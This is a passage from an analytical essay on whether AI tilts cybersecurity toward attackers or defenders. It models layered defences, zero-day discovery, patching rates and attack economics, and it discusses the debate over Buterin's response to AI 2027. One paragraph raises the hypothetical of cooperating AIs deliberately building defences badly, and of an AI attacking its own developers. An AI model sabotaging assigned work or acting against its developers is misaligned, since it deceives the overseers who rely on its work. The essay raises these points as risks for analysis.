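Ten independent layers of defence that each fail 43% of the time keep an attacker's chance of getting through in five attempts at about 0.1%. Keeping it at 0.1% against five million attempts takes 27 such layers. Lohn concludes that small improvements in defence can offset exponential growth in attacks, although going from 10 to 27 independent layers would be a large project for most companies.

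The conclusion is weaker for an attacker that learns. Lohn also considers the case where a layer stays broken once the attacker breaks it, so the attempts needed for each layer add up instead of multiplying. If each of 15 layers takes about 20 attempts to break, the attacker needs only about 285 attempts, and the defender has to catch it within those attempts. Lohn calculates that if each attempt has a 5% chance of being noticed, and defenders repair every broken layer after each detection, the chance that any of 100,000 such attackers breaks through all the layers is less than 5%.

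That result depends heavily on the detection rate. If defenders notice only 1% of attempts, Lohn's formula gives a single attacker about a 6% chance of getting through, and at least one of 100,000 attackers almost certainly will. If defenders notice no attempts, one patient attacker always succeeds. Lohn's model therefore gives much less reason to rely on unmonitored layers than on monitored ones.

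### Can defenders find the flaws first?

AI could also change how many routes exist, because defenders can use it to find and fix flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when both sides search harder. In their model, an attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defenders have not found. If a piece of software has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A at random and the defenders find D, the attacker can expect

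zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search equally hard. If each side finds ten, the defenders have probably found only one of the attackers' ten, which leaves the attackers with nine zero-days. If each side finds 50, the attackers have about 25 zero-days. The number then falls to about nine when each side finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its border defences that an invader can exploit and a large enough army leaves none.

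The model assumes that the number of flaws is finite, that nobody adds new ones during the search, and that the attacker and defenders find flaws independently. If both sides use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defenders do better than the model predicts, because each fix is more likely to remove a flaw the attacker has found.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether defenders can find enough flaws to leave attackers short. Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that attackers are unlikely to find the same flaws as defenders, so defenders' searches barely reduce the number of flaws attackers can use. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports a model by Katie Moussouris in which the two sides' discoveries overlapped by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature software. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's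 formula, the share of the attacker's flaws that defenders also know equals the share of all flaws that defenders have found (D/N). If discoveries were random, a 0.8% overlap would mean that defenders had found less than 1% of the flaws, far from the point at which more searching starts to help them.

AI has greatly increased the search for software flaws since April 2026, and the number of exploited flaws has grown more slowly than the number published. If the supply of flaws were running out, attackers should eventually have fewer zero-days, but Google's count rose from 8 to 11 a month. This could be because the search has not yet passed the halfway point or because attackers are now searching harder than defenders. The count also covers all software, so a few well-searched programs could be running out of flaws without visibly changing the total.

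A larger problem is that the model treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies the model to organisations that lag behind in security, refers instead to flaws that the defender has "identified and fixed". If owners install the fix in time for only a share f of the flaws defenders find, the attacker has A × (1 − f × D/N) usable flaws. The table gives the result for 100 flaws when both sides find the same number.

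| Flaws each side finds | All fixed in time | 80% fixed in time | 26% fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 44 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 | 69 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 74 |

The 26% is the share of listed flaws that organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed in 2025. It differs slightly from f, but it shows how far behind patching can be. In this version of the model, more searching eventually helps defenders only if owners fix more than half of the discovered flaws in time. Otherwise each new discovery adds to what attackers can use, up to 100. How fast owners patch then determines whether AI bug finding helps defenders at all, so CISA's three-day deadlines matter more than they would if patching only closed one route at a time.

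The model probably still understates the harm, because a published fix shows the flaw to attackers who had not found it. It may overstate the harm from flaws that are no use without another route into the network.

### The case that defence wins in the end

Developers can avoid the patching problem if they find the flaws before releasing the software. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, relies on this point in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and, in one ending, wipes out humanity. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous power while everyone else's defences barely improve. He agrees that a superhuman bug finder would find many flaws if only attackers had it. But if everyone has one, he argues, developers will run it on their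 code before release and leave nothing for attackers to find.

Buterin supports this with a trend line of falling bug rates, but it is weak evidence because an AI research tool compiled it. His argument from the structure of software is better. He expects bugs to persist where it is hard to specify what people want, and in programs whose makers would rather add features than improve security. He thinks critical systems can avoid both problems because their makers can isolate the few parts that matter and have AI prove that the code behaves as intended. *Uphold Voluntarism Digital Defense* adds that software, unlike physical walls, can have nearly perfect boundaries at little cost. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), Schneier also writes that "the endgame" favours defenders who use AI.

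Socher's *AI Safety Paradox* gives a formula for how many routes a defender can close: a budget of B, at a cost of c per route, closes B/c routes. With $1 million and a cost of $10,000 per route, that is 100 routes. If the network has 10,000 routes, the defender can close them all once the cost falls to $100. The formula leaves out the period when the cost is still falling, during which attackers benefit from cheap AI too. For the formula to hold, c must also cover all the work of closing a route. Finding a flaw may become almost free while testing the fix and interrupting a hospital's systems to install it remain expensive.

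Experience is a reason to doubt strong promises of security. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) describes how attackers routinely break systems that came with credible assurances. At that year's Pwn2Own hacking contest, one person, Manfred Paul, successfully attacked Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, despite decades of research on defence. A proof covers only the code and properties somebody chose to verify. It would not have corrected the wrong router setting at Zero Energy or made Advanced require MFA.

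Old software is a further obstacle. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on legacy programs if defenders can find flaws in them but can't reliably patch them. He suggests putting an AI filter in front of such programs to block malicious input, which is less effective than a fix but much easier to install. Allodi and colleagues recommended a similar filter for factories that cannot update their control systems, but an AI filter would have to recognise many kinds of attack rather than one popular exploit.

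Buterin concedes that defence fails if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, and his critics focus on this. Kokotajlo thinks defenders probably could not overcome a six-month lead. Demski objects that the best AIs in the scenario all cooperate, so those asked to build the defences could deliberately build them badly. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, replies that people could also ask human experts for ideas and become suspicious if the AI missed the good ones.

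These objections are strongest when the attacker is an AI acting against its own developers. They are weaker when the attackers are criminals, who mostly use the same commercial models that defenders can buy, or open models that trail them by some months. Against criminals, Buterin's condition roughly holds, and defenders lose mainly where they are slow to use the tools they have.

### One chosen target or ten thousand

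Even if closing the common routes no longer protects a determined attacker's chosen victim, it may still limit how many victims that attacker can afford. Herley distinguishes attacks whose cost barely grows with the number of victims from attacks that need separate work on each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 organisations each have the same 20 routes as the network above. An attacker has $1 million and stops working on an organisation once inside. Trying a cheap route costs $10. The table shows the expected number of compromised organisations for two costs of trying a hard route.

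| Cost of trying a hard route | Cheap routes open | Cheap routes closed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | about 6,600 | 50 |
| $10 | about 8,600 | 5,000 |

If each try at a hard route costs $1,000, a compromise through that route costs the attacker $20,000 on average, compared with $33 through a cheap one. Closing the cheap routes everywhere then cuts total compromises by over 99%, even when the attacker is willing to try every route. If each try costs $10, a compromise through a hard route costs $200, and closing the cheap routes cuts the total by only 42%.

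The cost per try hardly matters when an attacker has chosen one target. Trying all 17 hard routes costs at most $17,000, which the attacker can easily afford, so the chance of success is 58% in both cases. A defence ministry should therefore expect little protection from the effort an attack takes, whereas an economy of ordinary businesses depends heavily on that protection.

Herley's earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) adds that an attacker who spends effort on each victim must find victims worth more than average, which is possible only if value is visible and concentrated in a few victims. As the effort per victim falls, smaller organisations become worth attacking.

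Defenders can try to make attacks take more effort again. Herley gives the example of address space layout randomisation, which moves parts of a program to different places in memory each time it runs, so an exploit that works on one machine may fail on the next. He also suggests decoy bank accounts, a relatively unexplored approach that might waste criminals' time. Randomisation would probably do less against an AI attacker, which could adapt its exploit to each machine with far less effort than a person could. Decoys may work better, because touching one reveals the attacker, and in the 20-route example being caught mattered as much as failing.
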